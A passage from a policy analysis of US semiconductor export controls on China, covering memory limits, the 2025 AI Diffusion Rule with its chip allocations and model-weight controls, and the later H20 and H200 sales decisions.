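| Working memory (DRAM) | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less | Cell area below 0.0019 square microns, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
| Flash storage (NAND) | 128 layers or more | Unchanged |

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory's grid. In the usual layout, a cell that stores one bit takes up six times the square of the half-pitch. At the old limit of 18 nanometres (0.018 microns), that is 6 × 0.018² = 0.00194 square microns, almost exactly the new limit. BIS had converted the old limit into a cell area, which is harder to get around. A factory with a tighter layout, of four times the square, could use a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, which the old rule allowed, and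 still make smaller cells of 4 × 0.020² = 0.0016 square microns. The new limit covers such a factory.

The density test can cover stacked memory even if each layer uses old technology. Eight layers that each hold 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre together hold 0.8, well over the limit. BIS said that the previous definition had not covered HBM, and that it wanted to prevent future workarounds without changing the current impact of its controls on particular users.

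Although the leading manufacturers had advanced over the previous two years, BIS rewrote the memory limit at nearly the same level and left the limits for logic and storage unchanged. This is good evidence that BIS was not using a sliding scale for chip factories. In form, the limits match a fixed-capability goal.

It is harder to say that BIS aimed to hold China below a fixed level of chipmaking, because China had already passed the limit for logic chips. According to CSIS, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest, three months before BIS set the limit at 14 nanometres. The limit makes more sense as the point beyond which the United States refuses to help. That refusal also fits the goal of keeping the largest possible lead, since the gap between what China is allowed to make with American tools and what Taiwan can make grows each time Taiwan's most advanced process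 improves. AI also depends on the number of chips, which a process limit doesn't cover.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

Nvidia has long argued that controls of this kind defeat their own purpose. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, warned that they risk "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". Chinese customers who switch to Huawei bring it revenue, and they also report faults and help improve its software. Epoch AI describes this as a possible "flywheel", though the effect has barely begun.

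Even the prospect of controls can have this effect. CSIS reported that CXMT began acquiring equipment for HBM in February 2024, ten months before the rule and shortly after American commentators suggested memory as the next target. Chinese companies also rushed to stockpile foreign memory that August, days after Reuters reported that controls were likely.

BIS answered the objection only indirectly. It argued that China's drive for self-sufficiency is decades old, so the controls cannot have caused it. It acknowledged that China was responding to the controls by supporting research, building factories and funding toolmakers, but treated this as a reason for further controls. The first point is sound, though a policy can speed up something it did not start. The second is weaker, because if every Chinese response justifies more controls, it is unclear what would persuade BIS that they were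 counterproductive. BIS's case depends on the claim that China can spend as much as it likes and still fail to build chipmaking tools for a long time.

Production figures offer a partial test, but those for 2025 are a poor measure of Chinese self-sufficiency. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Huawei had got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Its main chip in 2025 used two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.45 million chips, more than the output of both years combined.

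SMIC's capacity has since become less of a constraint on Huawei's chip production. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies. Memory is now the scarce part, which suggests that BIS chose well when it targeted memory in December 2024.

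Epoch AI built its estimate for 2026 by adding up Huawei's sources of memory, using Huawei's reported plans for the chips without HBM and its own model for the rest:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

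Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. To compare their computing power, Epoch AI multiplied the number of each chip by its total processing performance relative to Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output came to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. These figures reflect theoretical performance, and Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap wider. Only 16 per cent of Huawei's chips contain Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year.

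Other Chinese designers need the same scarce parts. Cambricon's target of 500,000 AI chips in 2026 depends on SMIC's wafers and on HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

Huawei's sales in China give the objection some support. Its chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, although the company concedes that reliable figures are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). A larger share is unsurprising when Washington has restricted the leading competitor, and it does not by itself mean more chips. The controls have given Huawei plenty of customers, but in September 2026 the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

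CXMT matters more for the objection because it could end the shortage. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, by the end of August 2026. Two people familiar with the matter said in October that CXMT would go ahead with production even though as few as 20 per cent of the chips were usable (Reuters, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). SK Hynix's yield is about 70 per cent, according to Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026). An ordinary business would hesitate to start at such a low yield, so CXMT's willingness suggests that the lack of foreign memory has made even very wasteful production worthwhile, as Nvidia's argument predicts. But Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships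 HBM* (2026) found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and Huawei would not name the supplier of its HBM.

So far the controls seem to have limited Chinese output more than they have stimulated it. That could change as the new memory factories mature. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's processors pull further ahead. These forecasts assume that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, so they are not proof that the controls will stop it from building them.

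In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output this year.

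## Deciding where frontier AI is trained: the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

In the last full week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips to every country. BIS explained that its earlier controls had dealt with countries of concern, whose militaries could benefit from even a few advanced chips. It now wanted to regulate where anyone could assemble enough chips to train the most advanced AI models. The rule also placed export controls on some of the trained models.

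### What the government wanted

The rule's main aim was to keep the most advanced AI models, and the means of making them, from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS argued that sending a chip or a model abroad always raises the risk of theft or diversion, even if it goes to a trusted buyer in an allied country. It thought the risk might be greatest at the frontier, which it defined as "the largest and most advanced models available at any given time". BIS had left "frontier" undefined in 2023. Under the new definition, the models covered by the aim change as more advanced ones appear.

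BIS feared largely the same harms as it had in December 2024. It added that a terrorist organisation could obtain an advanced model's parameters and keep the model's abilities permanently. This danger again fits the goal of keeping adversaries below a fixed level of capability better than the goal of keeping them behind the frontier.

BIS's second aim was to have companies build the largest chip clusters in places with a low risk of diversion. The White House fact sheet expressed a national aim more openly, warning against offshoring AI and speaking of "keeping frontier training at home". The rule reflected both aims. Companies from close allies could train frontier models in their own countries, which fits a concern about theft. But American companies that wanted BIS's broadest approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, a requirement that the risk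 of theft in Japan or Norway hardly explains.

BIS also wanted foreign data centres to meet American security standards. The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", meaning that other countries should build their AI on American technology. In the preamble, BIS wrote of technological leadership instead of using that phrase. It said that American developers might need large clusters abroad to serve foreign customers and keep their lead.

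These aims conflict, because exporting more chips raises the risk of diversion, while refusing exports gives foreign suppliers an opening. BIS tried to reconcile them by allowing many exports in stages and under conditions. It needed only a limited delay, which it hoped would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures before the largest clusters and most advanced models spread around the world.

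### Three groups of countries

BIS began with a worldwide licence requirement for the upper tier of AI chips that it had defined in October 2023. It then treated buyers differently according to where they were and where their parent company had its headquarters:

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | The United States and 18 others | No licence if the buyer signs a certificate |
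| Countries of concern | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |
| All others | About 120 countries | Licences up to a national allocation, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators |

The count of 120 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The 18 partners were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). BIS said that their governments had taken measures against diversion, and that companies there were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. It did not explain its judgement on any individual country.

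A buyer in the first group had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the largest models. This dealt with part of the cloud problem that BIS had left open in 2023. BIS also told American cloud companies to consider it a warning sign if a customer from outside the group asked to train such a model. But a Chinese company could still rent chips to train a smaller model, and BIS placed no new restrictions on using finished models over the internet.

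### What a national allocation would buy

BIS gave each country in the third group an allocation for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. It came to 790,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips licensed to that country. To turn this into a number of chips, take Nvidia's H100, which performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers without sparse calculations:

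TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The White House rounded this to 50,000 chips. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them. The allocation could double if the country's government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

BIS said the allocations would let countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". A country that put all 49,900 chips in one data centre and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which BIS began to control models, in about 59 days. In practice, many buyers would share the allocation. BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger than existing ones by 2030, so a country with a fixed number of chips would fall further behind each year.

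A buyer outside the countries of concern could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of the national allocation. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders were within this limit, especially those from universities and medical institutions. One buyer with 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But 30 buyers each importing the maximum could bring in more chips in one year than a national allocation allowed in three. BIS tried to stop companies from splitting orders among subsidiaries by counting them all against the parent company, but this could work only if the seller knew who the parent was.

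BIS expected the worldwide system to add only 800 applications and other submissions, half the number of extra licence applications it had predicted for the 2022 China controls. The low figure makes sense only if most trade would qualify for the exceptions.

### Approved operators and the one-year lag

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become approved data-centre operators, which BIS called validated end users. There were two kinds of approval.

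Universal approval was for companies from the United States and the 18 partners. With a single authorisation, an operator could build data centres almost anywhere outside the countries of concern, subject to limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 25 per cent outside the first group of countries
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

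An American company that owns AI chips equal to a million H100s must keep at least 500,000 at home. It may put up to 250,000 in countries such as India, Poland or Brazil, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it needs at least four such countries to use its full share. It can put the remaining 250,000 in partner countries such as Japan.

National approval was open to companies from any country not of concern, and applied to one country at a time. Each operator had its own allocation there, which rose every quarter until 2027:

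| Date | Allocation per operator and country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company's licensed chips count against the country's allocation until BIS approves the company as an operator. After approval, the company's new chips count against its own allocation instead.

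BIS said it had estimated the size of the cluster needed to train the most advanced models and had set the allocations "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". The table therefore implies that BIS expected a leading developer to need about 270,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

This is a fixed-lag goal, more explicit than anything in the earlier preambles. But BIS applied it to operators it had vetted, in countries it did not consider adversaries, and China received no allocation. The number is therefore evidence of how far behind the United States wanted friendly countries' data centres to be, but little evidence of how large a gap it wanted with China.

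The lag also depended on BIS's forecast of how fast the leading clusters would grow. BIS published three years of allocations at once to make the rules predictable for industry. If the leading clusters had grown twice as fast as BIS expected, the approved operators would have been more than a year behind, unless officials changed the table. BIS planned to review allocations for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

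Approved operators also needed further permission to train a model above BIS's limit outside the first group of countries. They could not have ties to the militaries or intelligence services of countries of concern, and had to make sure that nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance. They had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. This last condition advanced the aim of having AI run on "American rails" more than any other part of the rule, because an operator that wanted large numbers of Nvidia chips had to give up Huawei's.

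BIS's security standards required compliance with the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud services, vetted staff, no windows in the core server areas, and either roving guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. They also limited how quickly data could leave a system that held an advanced model. Any connection that could leak the model within six months had to go through a narrow interface designed for a purpose such as answering users' questions. For example, if the model's parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, a thief could copy them in 100 days over a connection that carries 10 gigabytes a day, so that connection would need such an interface.

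### Controlling the trained model

A thief who copies a model's parameters, also known as weights, does not need the chips that produced them. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model, meaning one whose developer has not published them, if the developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations in training. By the usual rule of thumb, which BIS included in the rule, a model with a trillion parameters reaches this level with about 16.7 trillion tokens of training data:

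6 × 1 trillion × 16.7 trillion ≈ 10²⁶

That is about 83 times the computation needed for the model in the October 2023 example. A developer with 10,000 A100s would have to run them for two and a half years.

BIS gave two reasons for starting the controls at models trained with 10²⁶ operations. Weaker models were already available around the world, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts also expected the next generation, trained with that much computation, to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS admitted that computation was only a "reasonable proxy" for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

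An exception let companies from the first group of countries store such weights in secure facilities anywhere outside the countries of concern. Other applicants faced a presumption of denial. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to US export law, which included practically every advanced AI chip outside China.

BIS added a rule about training data to make the limit harder to evade. Developers can use one model to write training material for another, which can then learn the same things with much less computation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished material from a single closed model, the developer had to add the computation used to train the closed model to the new model's total. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations on enough such material from a closed model that took 8 × 10²⁵ would count as at least 1.3 × 10²⁶ and need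 a licence.

BIS exempted openly published weights. It knew of no open model above the limit, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small companies build translation software on them, for example, and independent researchers use them to study safety. A developer could also train an open model further without needing a licence, as long as the additional training stayed within 25 per cent of the relevant computation or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. (The preamble has 2 × 10²⁵, but the other figure is in the binding text.)

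### A limit that rises with the best open model

A note in the binding text lets the limit on closed models move. In effect:

Limit = 10²⁶ or N, whichever is larger

N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best openly published one, using the most efficient published methods. Officials would compare capability by combining the results of widely used benchmarks. BIS specified that N should not fall when methods improve, so that companies could rely on the figure.

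Suppose the best open model takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to match. The limit is then 10²⁶. A year later someone publishes a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The limit rises to 4 × 10²⁶, and an American company can export a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence. The year after, researchers find a way to match the same open model with half the computation, but the limit stays at 4 × 10²⁶.

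By design, whether a closed model needs a licence depends on how it compares with the best open model. A model that is too dangerous to export one year can become exportable the next without any change in what it can do. BIS was therefore protecting whatever lead closed models had over open ones, but it did not specify a size for that lead.

BIS reasoned that an adversary has no incentive to steal a model weaker than one anyone can download. It also expected powerful models to keep appearing abroad, which would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier "ineffective". Officials had loosened the limits on computer exports in the 1990s for much the same reason. In both cases, officials could still have thought the technology dangerous after they stopped controlling it.

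The provision also gave foreign developers some influence over American policy, because a Chinese company could raise the limit by publishing a strong enough model. The government would then have to let American companies export closed models of similar ability or write a new rule.

### The 10²⁶ limit and the models of 2026

Developers' later practice suggests that BIS set the starting limit too high for its purpose. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this was true even of models that had advanced the frontier, and that in many cases the figure was far lower. backslashN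 noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes the later stages of training.

If the rule had been in force, Anthropic could therefore have exported the weights of most of its 2026 models without a licence under this control, except where the rule about training data put them over the limit. The statement allows for exceptions among the largest models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the company's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more compute.

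The underlying problem is that the limit measures training computation, and developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of it. If training becomes twice as efficient every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in January 2027. To keep controlling the same level of ability, a government would have to lower its limit by the same factor, but BIS had provided only for raising it.

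Greater efficiency also weakens the chip limits. A buyer that used the full small-order exemption for three years would have about 5,100 H100s. It would need more than a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about nine and a half months to perform 5 × 10²⁵. backslashN concluded that the Anthropic figures were bad news for most international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power.

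That may go too far. A buyer with 5,100 chips would also need Anthropic's methods, and BIS noted in 2025 that developers of closed models keep their best algorithms to themselves. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, not only for the final training run. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The evidence is a stronger argument against limiting the computation used to train a single model than against limiting the number of chips.

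Anthropic and OpenAI have since discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which is based on how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular tasks. A limit based on loss would partly solve the efficiency problem, because a method that produces a more capable model usually also lowers its loss. But loss does not capture what a model learns in later training, and companies rarely published it until recently, so BIS could not easily have used it in January 2025.

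### Objections from companies and partner governments

On the day the rule was announced, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer, and that it would control technology already common in gaming computers. The point about gaming computers was weak, because BIS had extended a licence exception to chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Sellers could use the exception everywhere except in the countries of concern or for sales to those countries' companies.

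The more serious objection was that the rule would make American companies less competitive. Oracle, which rents out computing power, warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese companies. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly said that customers in the third group of countries would doubt whether they could get enough American chips and would look for a supplier without such limits.

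The rule's defenders answered that China had few chips to sell. Huawei's small output in 2026 supports that argument so far. But data centres last for years, so a government planning one in 2025 had to consider who would supply its chips in 2030. The allocations ran only to 2027, and BIS declined to say what would follow.

Smith wanted the government to keep the rule's security standards but remove its limits on quantity. This proposal separates the aim of preventing theft of chips and models from the aim of keeping the largest training runs in the United States and allied countries. Good security should prevent most theft. Limits on quantity are needed for the second aim, or if the government doubts that the security will hold. BIS had some reason to doubt it, since Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips.

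Anthropic supported the rule but wanted parts of it to be stricter. It asked BIS to lower the limit for the small-order exemption, because smugglers could use the exemption. It also asked BIS to allow more chips to countries in the third group that had secure data centres and agreements with the United States.

Partner governments objected mainly to their place in the list. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners. Poland, a member of NATO, had the same allocation as countries with no American alliance. The European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. The division also restricted trade within the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely. A German company that bought chips under the exemption could not resell them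 to a Polish one without permission from Washington.

The White House had a partial answer to Poland's complaint. Poland could double its allocation by signing an agreement, and approved operators from America or Germany could build there without using any of that allocation. The US government expected a 7 per cent share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips for a large operator. Polish customers would have plenty of computing power, but foreign companies would own much of it. That was part of the complaint from a government that wanted its own AI industry, but it was close to the aim of US officials who wanted the world to rely on American technology.

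Critics also disliked the timing. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret and issued it days before a new president took office. The White House replied that it had spent ten months consulting companies, members of both parties in Congress and foreign allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days to comment and prepare, and received 67 comments.

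### Withdrawal

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with partner countries. It told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No company ever had to comply with the allocations or the control on model weights, but as late as August 2026, BIS regulations still contained instructions for exporting chips to a country with a national allocation.

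## Selling older chips to keep China dependent: aims restated in 2025

The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, kept the aim of denying China the most powerful AI chips. But from that summer, some senior officials defended selling China weaker ones, arguing that Chinese developers would then keep relying on American technology. The Biden administration had also let China buy weaker chips, but mainly to avoid interfering with ordinary trade. These Trump officials presented the sales as a way to hold back China's chip industry.

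### The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". None of these reasons concerns China. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries".

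BIS thus gave up its plan to steer where friendly countries trained frontier models, along with the one-year lag for approved data-centre operators, but kept its controls on China. According to *Trade Compliance Flash*, a client note from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the withdrawal returned the chip controls to where they stood in December 2024, with sales permitted to many destinations and strict limits for China.

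BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. One covered the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, another covered protecting supply chains from diversion, and in the third BIS warned of the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. Two months later, the Commerce Secretary argued that Chinese developers should use American chips. An official could hold both views by applying the warning only to restricted chips, but the Secretary was presenting Chinese use of American hardware as an advantage after BIS had presented it as a danger.

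BIS took 18 months to formally remove the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS deleted most of it, including the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### The AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House said it wanted to sell the whole American "stack", from chips to models and applications, to countries that join an American AI alliance. It warned that failing to meet their demand would be an "unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals (quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*). CNAS (2025) saw this as a marked change from the Biden approach, which had relied heavily on restriction. The goal was less new, since Biden's White House had also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

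The plan was restrictive toward China. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises its aims as preventing China from using American technology to close the gap in AI, and denying adversaries access to American computing power. The first is a frontier-relative goal because it concerns relative position, though the White House did not say how far behind China should stay. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the aim more narrowly, as denying adversaries "the most advanced chips". Under that narrower aim, the government could still allow China to buy a great deal of computing power in the form of less advanced chips.

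The White House's argument about dependence in the plan concerned allies. It wanted them to buy American so that they would not come to depend on China. By then, officials were already applying the same reasoning to China itself.

### The H20, from free sale to a share of revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within the October 2023 limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 and performance density of about 2.9 put it just outside both tiers of restriction, so Nvidia could sell it in China without notifying BIS. Nvidia limited the chip's calculation speed but gave it fast memory, which those limits did not measure and which matters a great deal for running a trained language model.

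On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The government informed the company directly instead of publishing a rule, so there is no preamble setting out its aims. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated concern was that the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The October 2022 controls had the same end-use aim, but the government was now applying it to a chip within the published limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for inventory it could no longer sell.

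The government reversed itself within about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal over magnets, for which American manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip". Officials would have been unlikely to allow H20 sales in exchange for magnets if they thought the chip gave China a serious military advantage, though a government can trade away a control that it still considers useful.

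BIS began issuing licences in August. On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China, and he called the H20 "obsolete". The payment served no security aim, since a chip is equally useful to a weapons laboratory whether or not the US Treasury takes a share. It was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

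### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the United States would receive 25 per cent. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation due after them.

BIS carried out the decision in the rule that moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In the preamble, printed in the Federal Register (2026), it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". It attached these conditions, among others:

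- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau come to no more than half of those to American customers.
- The exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The buyer screens its customers, to keep barred organisations from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.

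If American customers have received one million H200s, Nvidia can apply to send China up to 500,000. A chip made only for China would have no American customers, so its allowance would be zero, and Nvidia cannot use this route to sell another chip designed to avoid the limits.

BIS wrote that it intended the conditions to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Read literally, this aim is satisfied by any American lead, however small. It is much weaker than the "as large of a lead as possible" that National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan sought in 2022. It is close to what Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, described as just trying "to keep ahead". The preamble contains no account of Chinese weapons or surveillance, and no argument about dependence or Huawei.

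The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, although Nvidia has its chips made largely in Taiwan. The laboratory tests are one reason for this restriction, and tariff revenue is another. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

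### The argument for keeping China dependent

On 15 July 2025, Lutnick argued on CNBC for selling older chips to China. He said the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and he wanted to sell enough of the fourth-best for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that sales of a less capable Nvidia chip would deprive Huawei of a "giant market share in China" that it could use to grow and compete abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in such sales, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in April 2026.

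The argument has four steps:

1. Chinese companies buy the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.
2. Their developers go on writing software for Nvidia chips.
3. Huawei sells fewer chips, earns less and improves more slowly.
4. The United States keeps influence over Chinese AI, because Chinese developers need products that it can withhold.

In December 2024 BIS wanted both to slow China's AI and to impair its chip industry. Withholding chips helps slow China's AI but sends customers to Huawei. In 2025 Lutnick and Sacks were willing to let Chinese developers have more computing power to try to weaken Huawei later.

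#### Whether China buys

The first step has mostly failed because Beijing resisted it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had offended senior Chinese officials. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

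The H200 met similar resistance. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence". In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. American approvals were not the obstacle by then, as Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that the number of licensed buyers was growing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The low figure may have reassured members of Congress who feared helping China, but it was a setback for those who wanted to keep China dependent on American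 chips.

Beijing relented a little in August. Tom's Hardware reports in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that ByteDance and Tencent received chips, but that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

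Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that sales then reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, with about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. So the first step did not fail completely. But on 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, where Beijing had been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

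#### Whether developers stay with Nvidia's software

More evidence supports the second step. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software that Nvidia has built up since 2006 and that does not officially run on Huawei's chips. A team that switches to Huawei's chips has to replace its CUDA code, find new bugs and tune everything again for speed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

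The reliance is weaker for developers who write their models in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit that can run on several makers' chips. They still depend on someone making PyTorch work well on Huawei's chips, and Huawei has a strong incentive to fund that work.

Licensed sales of older chips may also add little to China's dependence on Nvidia's software. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If so, Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's software while Beijing was turning away the H200.

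#### Whether Huawei loses business

The third step depends on what limits Huawei's sales. Suppose Chinese companies want two million AI chips a year, Huawei can make one million, and Nvidia's permitted chip is as good as Huawei's. If Nvidia sells 800,000, Huawei still sells its full million, and China gets 1.8 million chips instead of the one million it would have without Nvidia. Huawei loses sales only if Nvidia sells more than a million.

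China in 2026 resembles this example, since Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand, so American chips mostly add to China's computing power without displacing Huawei's. They may still force Huawei to lower its prices, which would leave it less money for research. The step will also become more plausible if Chinese factories overcome their shortage of memory, because Huawei would then have to compete for buyers. But Beijing can protect Huawei from that competition by blocking imports, as it has already done.

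#### What influence the United States would gain

The US government cannot take back an H200 once it is in a Chinese data centre. Its influence comes from threatening to stop later deliveries, which works best against a buyer with no alternative. Carrying out the threat drives buyers to look for other suppliers. The government cut off H20 sales to China in April 2025, then spent the summer telling Chinese companies that they should rely on American chips. A cautious Chinese company would have concluded that it should not. Lutnick made this worse by describing the purpose in public, because a policy of creating dependence works better when buyers do not know its purpose.

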